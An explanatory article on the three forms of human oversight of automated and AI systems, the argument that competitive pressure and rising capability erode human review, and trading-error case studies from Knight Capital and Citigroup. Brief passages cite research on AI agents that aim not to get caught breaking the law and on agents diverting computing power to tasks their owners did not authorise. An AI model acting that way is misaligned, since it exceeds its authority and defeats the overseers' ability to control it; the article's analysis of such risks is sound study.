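# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight, and whether it erodes as AI grows more capable

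## What the three forms of human oversight are

Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. Engineers, soldiers and lawmakers commonly distinguish three arrangements. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human in command decides whether to use the system and for what. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over decisions that people used to make, it becomes less clear which of these arrangements can last once the system is faster than its overseers or better at the task.

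For example, a woman asks a bank for an 8,000-euro loan to buy a used van, and the bank uses software to judge applications. With a human in the loop, the software reads her income, debts and payment history and recommends a refusal. The recommendation waits in a queue until a loan officer opens the file and agrees or disagrees. The applicant hears nothing until then, so she has to wait longer if the officer is ill.

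With a human on the loop, the software refuses the applicant within seconds and sends the letter itself. An officer has a screen showing the day's refusals by town, average loan size and complaints. If refusals in one town jump from 20 to 60 percent overnight, he can halt the system and reverse what it did. Probably nobody reads her file unless she complains.

With humans in command, the bank's managers oversee how the software is used but never hear about individual loans, such as the one for the van. Last year they decided that the software may judge consumer loans but not mortgages, and they capped its loans at 10,000 euros. The cap is a preset limit, which people fix in advance and the software enforces without asking anyone at the time. The managers can also withdraw the software and send every application back to staff.

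A bank can use all three forms at once, with officers approving large loans and monitoring small ones under rules that management wrote. Approval can prevent a wrong decision. Monitoring mostly shortens a run of wrong decisions, since the early ones have already taken effect by the time anyone notices. Command limits how much the system can get wrong.

### The 2019 definitions

The three terms appear together in the European Commission's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote at the Commission's request. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released four months earlier, had ten requirements, and the one on oversight was titled "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)".

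Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the group's final wording. Human in the loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Human in command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. The group also includes in this third form deciding not to use a system, setting levels of human discretion while it runs, and being able to override its decisions.

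The group added to its definition of human in the loop that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A driver who had to approve each pulse of an anti-lock brake would hit the car in front, and a mail user who had to confirm every message the spam filter removed would get little benefit from the filter. This is a large concession, because it means that Europe's guidelines on oversight do not treat case-by-case approval as the norm. In return, the group asked for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over a system, other things being equal.

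The group's definition of human on the loop is also broader than the common one. It includes the engineers who choose the training data or change the threshold for refusals before the software judges any applicants. In common usage, and in nearly all military usage, the person on the loop is an operator monitoring a running system, not someone designing it. A bank that corrected its model thoroughly before launch and then glanced at a monthly summary could plausibly claim a human on the loop under the 2019 definition, but an air-defence operator would say it had none.

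The guidelines define human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication the Commission issued on the day the guidelines came out, repeats the three definitions in a footnote, but shortens this one to "the human intervention in every decision cycle". The word "capability" may have been cut only to save space, but the cut changes the meaning. A bank where an officer could stop any loan but never does would meet the guidelines' definition but not the footnote's, which requires her to intervene in every loan.

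### Where the terms come from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again, so the signal travels in a loop. A human is in the loop when a person carries out one of these steps. In the critique *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase as early as 1965, in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into two kinds, closed loops with a human in them and closed loops without.

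The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that by 2047 technology would complete the whole cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting in microseconds or less. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The plan also called for them to keep the ability to override the system instantly during a mission. These two aims are compatible only if the override applies to the mission as a whole, because no one can react fast enough to stop a single decision made in a microsecond.

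The terms reached a wider public through the campaign against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, classified robotic weapons by the level of human involvement in their actions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The report counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

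"In command", by contrast, comes from social policy. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body through which employers, trade unions and other civil groups comment on European Union policy. In May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an own-initiative opinion covering production, consumption, employment and society at large, by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Catelijne Muller of the Workers' Group, who drafted and presented the opinion as rapporteur, called for an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

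Muller explained in the EESC's announcement that she meant more than technical control, though her words could be read as a demand that people approve everything. People should also be in command of "if, when and how" AI enters daily life. That means deciding which tasks to hand over, whether to let a machine provide care or take medical decisions, and how much risk to safety or privacy to accept. These are questions for legislatures, works councils and boards rather than for an officer working through a queue of files.

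The Commission announced its expert group in March of the following year, and Muller, an interested party, told EU Reporter that the announcement took up all of the committee's requests. She also made the idea more demanding over time. In remarks that Agence Europe reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she wanted who decides to depend on the degree of risk, with humans making the high-risk decisions and a person able to explain the machine's reasons. Being in command would therefore include being in the loop for high-risk decisions.

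### Usage varies

The same terms refer to different arrangements across these literatures. After the 2012 report, Human Rights Watch (2013) had to match its vocabulary to that of the US Defense Department, whose term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a human supervisor. Some authors use "human in command" to mean that a person is actively involved in all decisions, which is nearly the opposite of what Muller meant.

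A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on which process counts as the loop. DiNapoli uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, including the choice to switch the cruise control on, but on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. He finds the same ambiguity in unmanned aircraft that fly beside a piloted fighter and take general instructions from its pilot. A pilot who "calls the play" might seem to be in the loop or on it, yet Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

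DiNapoli would drop these terms altogether. Besides the difficulty of drawing the loop, he objects that they set no threshold for how much a person must contribute, and that they draw attention away from the earlier work people do in designing and testing a system. He prefers "meaningful human control", which Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. They say it requires that people understand the system, can intervene in it and can answer for the result. This is a better standard but a less useful description, because it combines what position a person holds with whether the person does anything worthwhile there, and the two often need to be kept separate.

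In what follows, the three terms therefore describe positions only:

- Human in the loop (HITL): a person must act or approve before each decision of the system takes effect.
- Human on the loop (HOTL): the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.
- Human in command (HIC): people decide whether, when and for what to use a system, and can withdraw it.

Here, "the loop" means a single decision that affects the world, such as whether to approve one loan or fire one shot. A driver using cruise control is therefore on the loop for speed. Limits that people set before the system starts count as human-in-command oversight. This classification differs from the 2019 guidelines, but it reserves "human-on-the-loop" for people who watch the system as it operates.

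### How a reviewer can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A loan officer who would have approved the van loan on her own reading sees "refuse" at the top of the file and starts to notice reasons for refusing. Liu and Xu worry that people will over-rely on a machine once its accuracy surpasses human experience. The bias is hard to treat at that point because deferring to the system is sensible on most files.

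Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many repeated requests for approval. It has become a familiar problem with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps without instruction at each one. Suppose an agent handles the bank's correspondence and asks a clerk for permission before it opens a record, changes an address or sends a letter. The clerk reads the first ten requests carefully, but by the two-hundredth she is pressing "yes" just to dismiss the request. Approval fatigue differs from automation bias because it can happen even if she doesn't trust the agent.

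The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the officer stops 40 of the 50, her catch rate is 80 percent and ten wrong decisions reach applicants. An officer who rejected every recommendation would score 100 percent, so the rate means little without a count of the correct recommendations she rejected.

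The bank cannot calculate the catch rate from its own records either. The log shows which recommendations the officer overruled, but the errors she missed look the same as correct approvals. If she overrules one recommendation in a thousand, she may have stopped reading the files, or the software may err only once in a thousand. To find out which, the bank has to plant files with known errors among the real ones or pay a second team to assess a sample from scratch.

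### Four forms of erosion

Erosion here means a loss of human control, whether or not the loss does harm. Anti-lock brakes, for example, work better without a person approving each action. Erosion takes four forms, which differ in what a bank could do about them.

The plainest way to erode oversight is to remove the check. The bank decides, for example, that loans under 10,000 euros no longer need an officer's review. Removal leaves traces because someone has to rewrite the procedure, and a regulator or journalist can compare the old version with the new one.

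A check can also become nominal, meaning that the person approves without any examination that could have changed the outcome. The officer still opens each file and presses the button, but she has 300 files to clear before lunch. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer quoted by Human Rights Watch, favoured autonomous weapons but held that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", a word perhaps chosen to rule out nominal approval.

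Loss of skill is slower. An officer who has spent five years agreeing or disagreeing with software has not assessed an applicant from the raw papers in that time, and her younger colleague never learned how. Both may examine every file conscientiously and still have little basis for questioning the software's recommendation.

In the remaining form, the reviewer can no longer understand what she is reviewing. She may be as skilled as ever, but the software now weighs thousands of signals in combinations that match nothing she learned about credit. Liu and Xu consider some autonomous systems already impossible to supervise directly, because the systems act faster than people react and reach decisions in ways that are hard to follow.

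Nominal approval, lost skill and lost understanding look alike from the outside, because in each case the officer agrees with the software at a very high rate. One way to tell them apart is to change the officer's conditions. If she catches planted errors once she has an hour for each file, her approval was nominal, and more staff would fix the problem. If extra time does not help, the bank can give her an old paper application with no recommendation attached. If she judges it badly, she has lost the skill and needs practice. If she judges it well but still misses the software's errors, she has lost understanding. More time and practice will not be enough then, and the bank needs another way to check the output, or simpler software.

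In all three cases the check still exists on paper. The procedure requires a human decision, the log has her name in it, and an auditor who compares the two will find no problem.

Monitoring and command can erode in the same ways. The officer on the loop may have a stop button but not know which patterns on the screen should make him press it. Managers may keep the formal right to withdraw the software after the bank has let go the staff who could judge loans without it. Switching it off would then stop the bank from lending.

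## The argument that human review slows AI and will be dropped

A bank's human checks could wear away because its staff lack time, practice or understanding. Some writers expect much the same thing almost everywhere, because each improvement in AI makes human review more costly to keep and less useful. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human review caps how fast an AI system can work and how much it can do.
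2. Organisations that drop review therefore gain on rivals that keep it.
3. As the system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and get worse at finding them.
4. So organisations remove review, or keep it in name only.

The argument applies mainly to human-in-the-loop oversight, since a person who only watches a system doesn't slow it down. It is a prediction, and most of the people who make it are alarmed by the prospect.

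The writer Gwern Branwen put forward all three premises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was answering the proposal that AI could stay safe as a "tool" that only gives people information to act on, as a route planner does. Branwen expected users to prefer "agents" that act by themselves. He also thought human reviewers would eventually spoil more decisions than they corrected, leaving little reason to keep them.

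### How review caps speed

The cap comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers: the part of a job that you cannot speed up limits the gain on the whole. Suppose a share h of the job is human work at its old pace, and AI does the rest k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

In a ten-hour job with one hour of review, h is 0.1. If AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.09 hours and the whole job takes 1.09 hours, which is about nine times faster. The hour of review remains however fast the AI is, so no value of k can make the job more than ten times faster. A reviewer who works eight hours a day can also sign off only eight such jobs a day, no matter how many the AI finishes.

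The pressure to drop review grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. In the same example, cutting the review would have shortened the job from ten hours to nine before the AI was introduced, but would now shorten it from 1.09 hours to about five minutes, a twelvefold gain. Review has gone from a tenth of the job to 92 percent of it, although the reviewer is no slower. Branwen's example was high-frequency trading, where if a human accounts for half the delay in each decision, a faster algorithm can never make decisions more than twice as fast.

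Human review also limits the speed-up on real work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said leading models worked roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speed-up. The GDPval paper's own estimate, which includes time spent redoing failed outputs, was 1.12- to 1.39-fold. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a better model raises that 3.6-fold limit only if people can check its work faster.

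*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs chips, also found human review to be "the major bottleneck". Its only remedy was for the human designers to think through the main constraints, such as power and chip area, before the agent started. That shifts human judgement from approving results towards setting limits in advance.

The formula assumes that work and review don't overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), also on hardware design, points out that in practice they can, with a reviewer checking one part while the AI produces the next. The job then finishes sooner, though the reviewer works as many hours as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) raises another counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which here means that an organisation can use the extra capacity to take on more routine tasks instead of finishing the same one sooner. But if every additional task needs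 its own hour of review, the extra tasks only lengthen the reviewer's queue.

A better objection is that the unreviewed system is often not an option, because customers, patients or licensing authorities may refuse it. The AI can then be used only with the hour of review, so the choice is between a ninefold gain and no gain.

There is some evidence that people want humans to keep a role in decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions described rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 percent. In a German experiment by Starke and Lünich, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025),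 citizens considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human officials than when it replaced them. These attitudes are weak evidence of what people will accept once the automated service is cheaper or quicker, and the second Swiss survey is already three years old.

Human review may also end because people come to trust the system. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described human-in-the-loop oversight as today's default, and many expected to move to human-on-the-loop. One from the energy industry wanted to start with people in the loop, then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. So oversight can help a system gain acceptance, and the organisation can later use that acceptance to reduce oversight.

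### What rivals gain by dropping it

Slow human review becomes a competitive disadvantage once a rival does without it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, and possibly to become unable to compete at all. They see similar pressures in government and culture, where those who cede control would eventually replace those who resist. They also doubt that close oversight would work even if people attempted it, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex to follow. Armed forces face a similar pressure. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that faster operations leave commanders less time to deliberate.

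Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the pressure to drop human review in evolutionary terms. Natural selection, in biology or elsewhere, requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because they differ in design, developers base new ones on old ones, and users adopt some more than others. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so Hendrycks expects the first to do better and spread.

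The reasoning about agents also applies to review. Firms differ in how much they check, they keep routines that seem to work, and they copy successful rivals. If the firms that check least grow fastest, light checking will spread even if every manager would prefer to check more.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was far stronger and much harder to understand, and developers in the field adopted its approach. This is a real precedent, though developers gave up understanding of the system rather than approval of its decisions.

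The argument assumes that light checking is more profitable even after a firm has paid for its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that it often isn't. Among self-driving car companies, they say, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They also describe earlier races to the bottom on safety in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. In their account, such races end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. When a rule applies to every competitor, a firm can no longer gain an advantage by being less careful than the others.

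Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this failed with social media. Companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a feed. When a car crashes, by contrast, people know which company built it. A wrongly refused loan is probably closer to the social media case, since the applicant may never learn that the software erred. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

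*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing power to tasks that the owners did not authorise. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms together, but each firm decides what to spend as if it could not affect that risk. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off. Extra verification with no cut in capacity may not help, because when all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work earns less, which gives the agents a reason to divert again.

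Law can sometimes keep human review in place regardless of what the technology can do. One participant in the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so blocks a move to human-on-the-loop. But rules have to cover every serious competitor, including foreign ones, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence the rules. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could stop the selection pressure, but calls the coordination required unprecedented. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's, objects that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted, though that assumption has held so far.

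### Why a better system makes review worth less

Competition would matter less if review always paid for itself. It does so while

p × c × L > r

where p is the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, and r the cost of one review.

In an illustrative example, a bank's software errs on 2 percent of loan files, the loan officer catches half of the errors, each error costs $1,000, and each review costs $5 in staff time. Review saves $10 a file, twice what it costs. The bank then buys better software that errs on only 0.5 percent of files, and the officer, who has grown less watchful, catches only a fifth of the errors. Review now saves $1 a file and still costs $5, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $5,000. The rarer errors alone would have raised this threshold from $500 to $2,000, and the officer's reduced watchfulness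 raised it the rest of the way.

The formula overstates the reviewer's value because it ignores the correct decisions she overturns. If she wrongly overrules one good recommendation in 200, at a cost of $500 each time, she costs the bank about $2.50 a file, which is more than the $1 she saves. Branwen saw this happen in "advanced chess", where human players worked with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and in the end they lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

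The standard explanation for why the catch rate falls along with the error rate is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft, begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator must still do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

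Operators' skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

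The operator also lacks a current sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has had no such preparation and probably faces an unusual fault, which takes more skill to handle than normal running.

Operators' attention also fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but someone has to notice when it breaks, and operators do not effectively monitor equipment that has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

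Bainbridge's last argument applies even to an alert, practised operator, whose job of monitoring the computer she called "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, using more information and in less time. He cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, so he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If his own judgement was too poor to make the decisions, he has no sound basis for judging the computer's.

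She was describing people who monitor machines, but much of this also applies to people who approve decisions. A loan officer who reads 200 files a week might catch two errors a week with the bank's old software, but only one every five weeks with the new software. The officer then gets little practice at recognising errors and almost no reward for looking for them.

The catch rate could fall even if the officer never tired. Lijo modelled a reviewer who spends exactly as long on each draft as is worthwhile. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and one that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. On these figures, she should catch about 58 percent of errors when 2 percent of drafts are wrong, but only 15 percent when 1 percent are. Below an error rate of about 0.85 percent, she should not check at all. Until the AI reaches that rate, improving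 it makes review faster, but about 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with an error. The exact figures depend on how detection times vary, but the model shows that a catch rate can fall without negligence.

Before she can sensibly stop checking, though, she has to know the error rate. By Lijo's calculation, she would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold. She would presumably have to start the count again for a new model or a new kind of task.

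Hendrycks expects firms to use a cruder test. After months or years in which nobody needed to correct the AI, they will remove oversight "in the name of efficiency". At the bank, a manager using this test would think the software better than it is, because the officer's corrections fell partly through her inattention. She overruled one file in 100 under the old software and one in 1,000 under the new, a tenfold drop, while the software's errors fell only fourfold. The errors that reached customers fell from 1 percent of files to 0.4 percent.

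Several recent authors apply Bainbridge's point to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which prolonged use of automation weakened skill and vigilance. They worry that poor approvals may also feed back into the training of later systems. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that if AI does the routine work on which junior staff used to learn, nobody will gain the expertise needed to check it.

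None of these sources proposes giving up review. The Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that make people stop and think at important moments, and staff rotation to protect their attention. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift. These measures could raise the catch rate, but most of them also add to the time and effort that review takes. Making checks easier is more promising, because it improves both sides of the inequality. A study discussed in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found that people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or a mistake looked more serious.

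The illustration also held the loss per error at $1,000, which may be its weakest point. People give more capable systems larger jobs. Hendrycks himself imagines firms moving from detailed instructions to open-ended goals, then giving the AI bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Errors become rarer, but each can do far more damage. If the bank lets its improved software decide on mortgages, an error could easily cost more than the $5,000 at which review by even a tired officer pays again.

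This reply has two limits. First, larger jobs are usually harder to check, so the cost of review rises too. Catalini and colleagues note that AI caught on first where people could verify the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. Second, the bank may not bear the full loss from an error. Suppose an error costs $10,000 but the bank pays only $2,000, while borrowers and others pay the rest. With the new software and the inattentive officer, review saves $10 in all but only $2 for the bank, which still has to pay the officer $5. The bank will therefore drop the check, even though it saves more than it costs overall. Liability rules that make the bank pay the full $10,000 would give it a reason to keep the check, and Catalini and colleagues recommend rules of this kind.

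Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the market and predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". That is a good reason to keep checks on a mediocre system, but a weaker reason to keep them on one that rarely errs, which is the kind of system the argument concerns.

### What remains when approval goes

Even if all three premises are right, it does not follow that people lose control of the system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, and use "oversight" more narrowly than the European guidelines do. Control is operational, takes place before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place after the event. It often serves to detect and repair failures and to give people an incentive to avoid future ones.

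In the bank, the officer's approval and the preset limit on loan size are forms of control. A later audit, an applicant's appeal and a regulator's fine are oversight. If the bank stops requiring the officer's approval, the limit still holds and the auditors can still find what went wrong. But an audit cannot stop a bad loan. Manheim and Homewood stress that oversight prevents failures only when it triggers some form of control.

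Engineers have long relied on preset limits where a system works too fast for a person to approve each action, as with a car's fuel injector. Medical infusion pumps combine preset dose ranges with human monitoring, and automatic flight guidance works only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather. *AI as Normal Technology* lists similar controls for AI, such as circuit breakers that halt a system at a safety threshold and access rights restricted to what a task needs.

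Preset limits can substitute for human review only if someone can say beforehand what the system must not do, which is feasible for a fuel injector but much harder for an agent with an open-ended goal. After-the-fact oversight works only if people can detect the failure and undo it. That is possible for many fraudulent bank payments, but not for a fatal dose of a drug.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation for rough comparisons. In the illustration, the officer reads every file, catches a fifth of the errors and can correct all of those, so the bank fixes 20 percent. If she instead reads only the tenth of files that look most doubtful, she can spend ten times as long on each. If that tenth contains half of the errors and she catches 80 percent of them, the bank fixes 40 percent of all errors for the same hours of work. The gain depends on errors being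 concentrated in the files that look doubtful, so it would be lost if the AI were confidently wrong.

An organisation that stops requiring human approval for every output may end up with more human control than it had. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval only in cases involving large sums or vulnerable people.

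Competition also gives firms some reason to trim audits and limits, because audits cost money and tight limits turn away business. Both are easier to keep than human approval because they don't hold up every decision. But they still need people who can recognise a failure, and Bainbridge's argument concerns those people. The human-in-command decision about whether to build a system comes earlier and doesn't require anyone to keep up with the machine. Bainbridge wrote that where a fault develops within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, nobody should build the plant if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

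### What would count as evidence

Branwen granted that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of AI agents, but added that "the pressure will always be there". No human check that survives could count as evidence against this version of the argument. The argument becomes testable if it predicts where review will be dropped, and in what order.

If the argument is right, we would expect organisations to loosen review soonest where competition is fierce and errors do little harm or are hard to trace, and their rivals to follow. Where a rule requires review, each reviewer would handle more cases in less time and catch fewer of the errors planted to test them as the system improves. Organisations that restore checks after an accident would gradually relax them again once the accident is forgotten.

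The argument would be weaker if human review lasted for years in a competitive market where no law required it, and tests with planted errors showed that reviewers still caught a good share of them. It would also be weaker if firms that check more won customers or licences from firms that check less, or if organisations added checks as they gave AI larger tasks. Organisations should add those checks if the loss per error rises faster than the number of errors falls.

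Dropping human approval for a harmless task supports the argument's premises, but it is not evidence about human control where the stakes are high. High approval rates and rules that still require a human signature are also uninformative unless someone has tested what share of errors the reviewers catch.

People could remain in command even after human approval is dropped, so whether they do needs a separate test. The best evidence would be an organisation that restricted or withdrew a system it had come to depend on, and accepted the consequences.

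## Automated trading: preset limits instead of approval

Share trading is highly competitive and rewards speed, so if the argument is right, human approval should have disappeared there early. It did, long before modern AI. A pension fund that offered a million shares all at once would push the price down. Its broker therefore gives the whole "parent" order to software, which splits it into many small "child" orders and chooses a time, price and exchange for each from the latest quotes. If a person took five seconds to approve a child order, those quotes would be out of date and faster traders would have taken the good prices.

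Knight Capital, an American broker, had already used and retired one such program by 2003. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now considers professional trading without algorithms an exception. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) notes that a trader may still have to authorise orders before they go out. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading too, because the software has already set at least some of the details and one authorisation may cover many orders.

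### Knight Capital: watching without a limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital had people who could watch its automated trading and step in, the obvious substitute for approving each order, but it still lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, traced the loss to a missed step in a software installation. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm began installing new code on 27 July on its order router, the software that produced child orders. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of them, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, the program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

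Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg. Any marked order that reached the eighth server would now make Power Peg send child orders without stopping.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

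When the market opened, the eighth server started rapidly sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Senior staff saw at the open that a large position was building in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

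The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

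The people on the loop were paying attention once the market opened and saw that something was wrong. But they tried to understand the fault before disconnecting the router, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million even if they had disconnected the router within five minutes.

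A preset limit would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the position built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have acted almost at once. A limit that tight might sometimes have interrupted normal business, but a $200 million limit would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

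Requiring human approval for the software change could also have prevented Knight's loss. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. People have time to examine a software change, but not the orders it will produce.

### Citigroup: approving without reading

Ten years later, Citigroup came close to a far larger mistake with a person in the loop. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) both investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a London trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares on 2 May 2022, a bank holiday. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion.

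The trader checked the total. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counted 65 that came from hard blocks, meaning limits that a trader cannot override. The rest came from soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. The FCA's figures show what happened to the order:

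| Stage | Orders for single stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
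| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the order, while the two steps that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. The trader's approval was nominal, and approval fatigue may have contributed if traders were used to dismissing such windows.

The people who were supposed to monitor trading did little better. One team, which was covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them, even as it phoned trading desks to ask why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its e-mail about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

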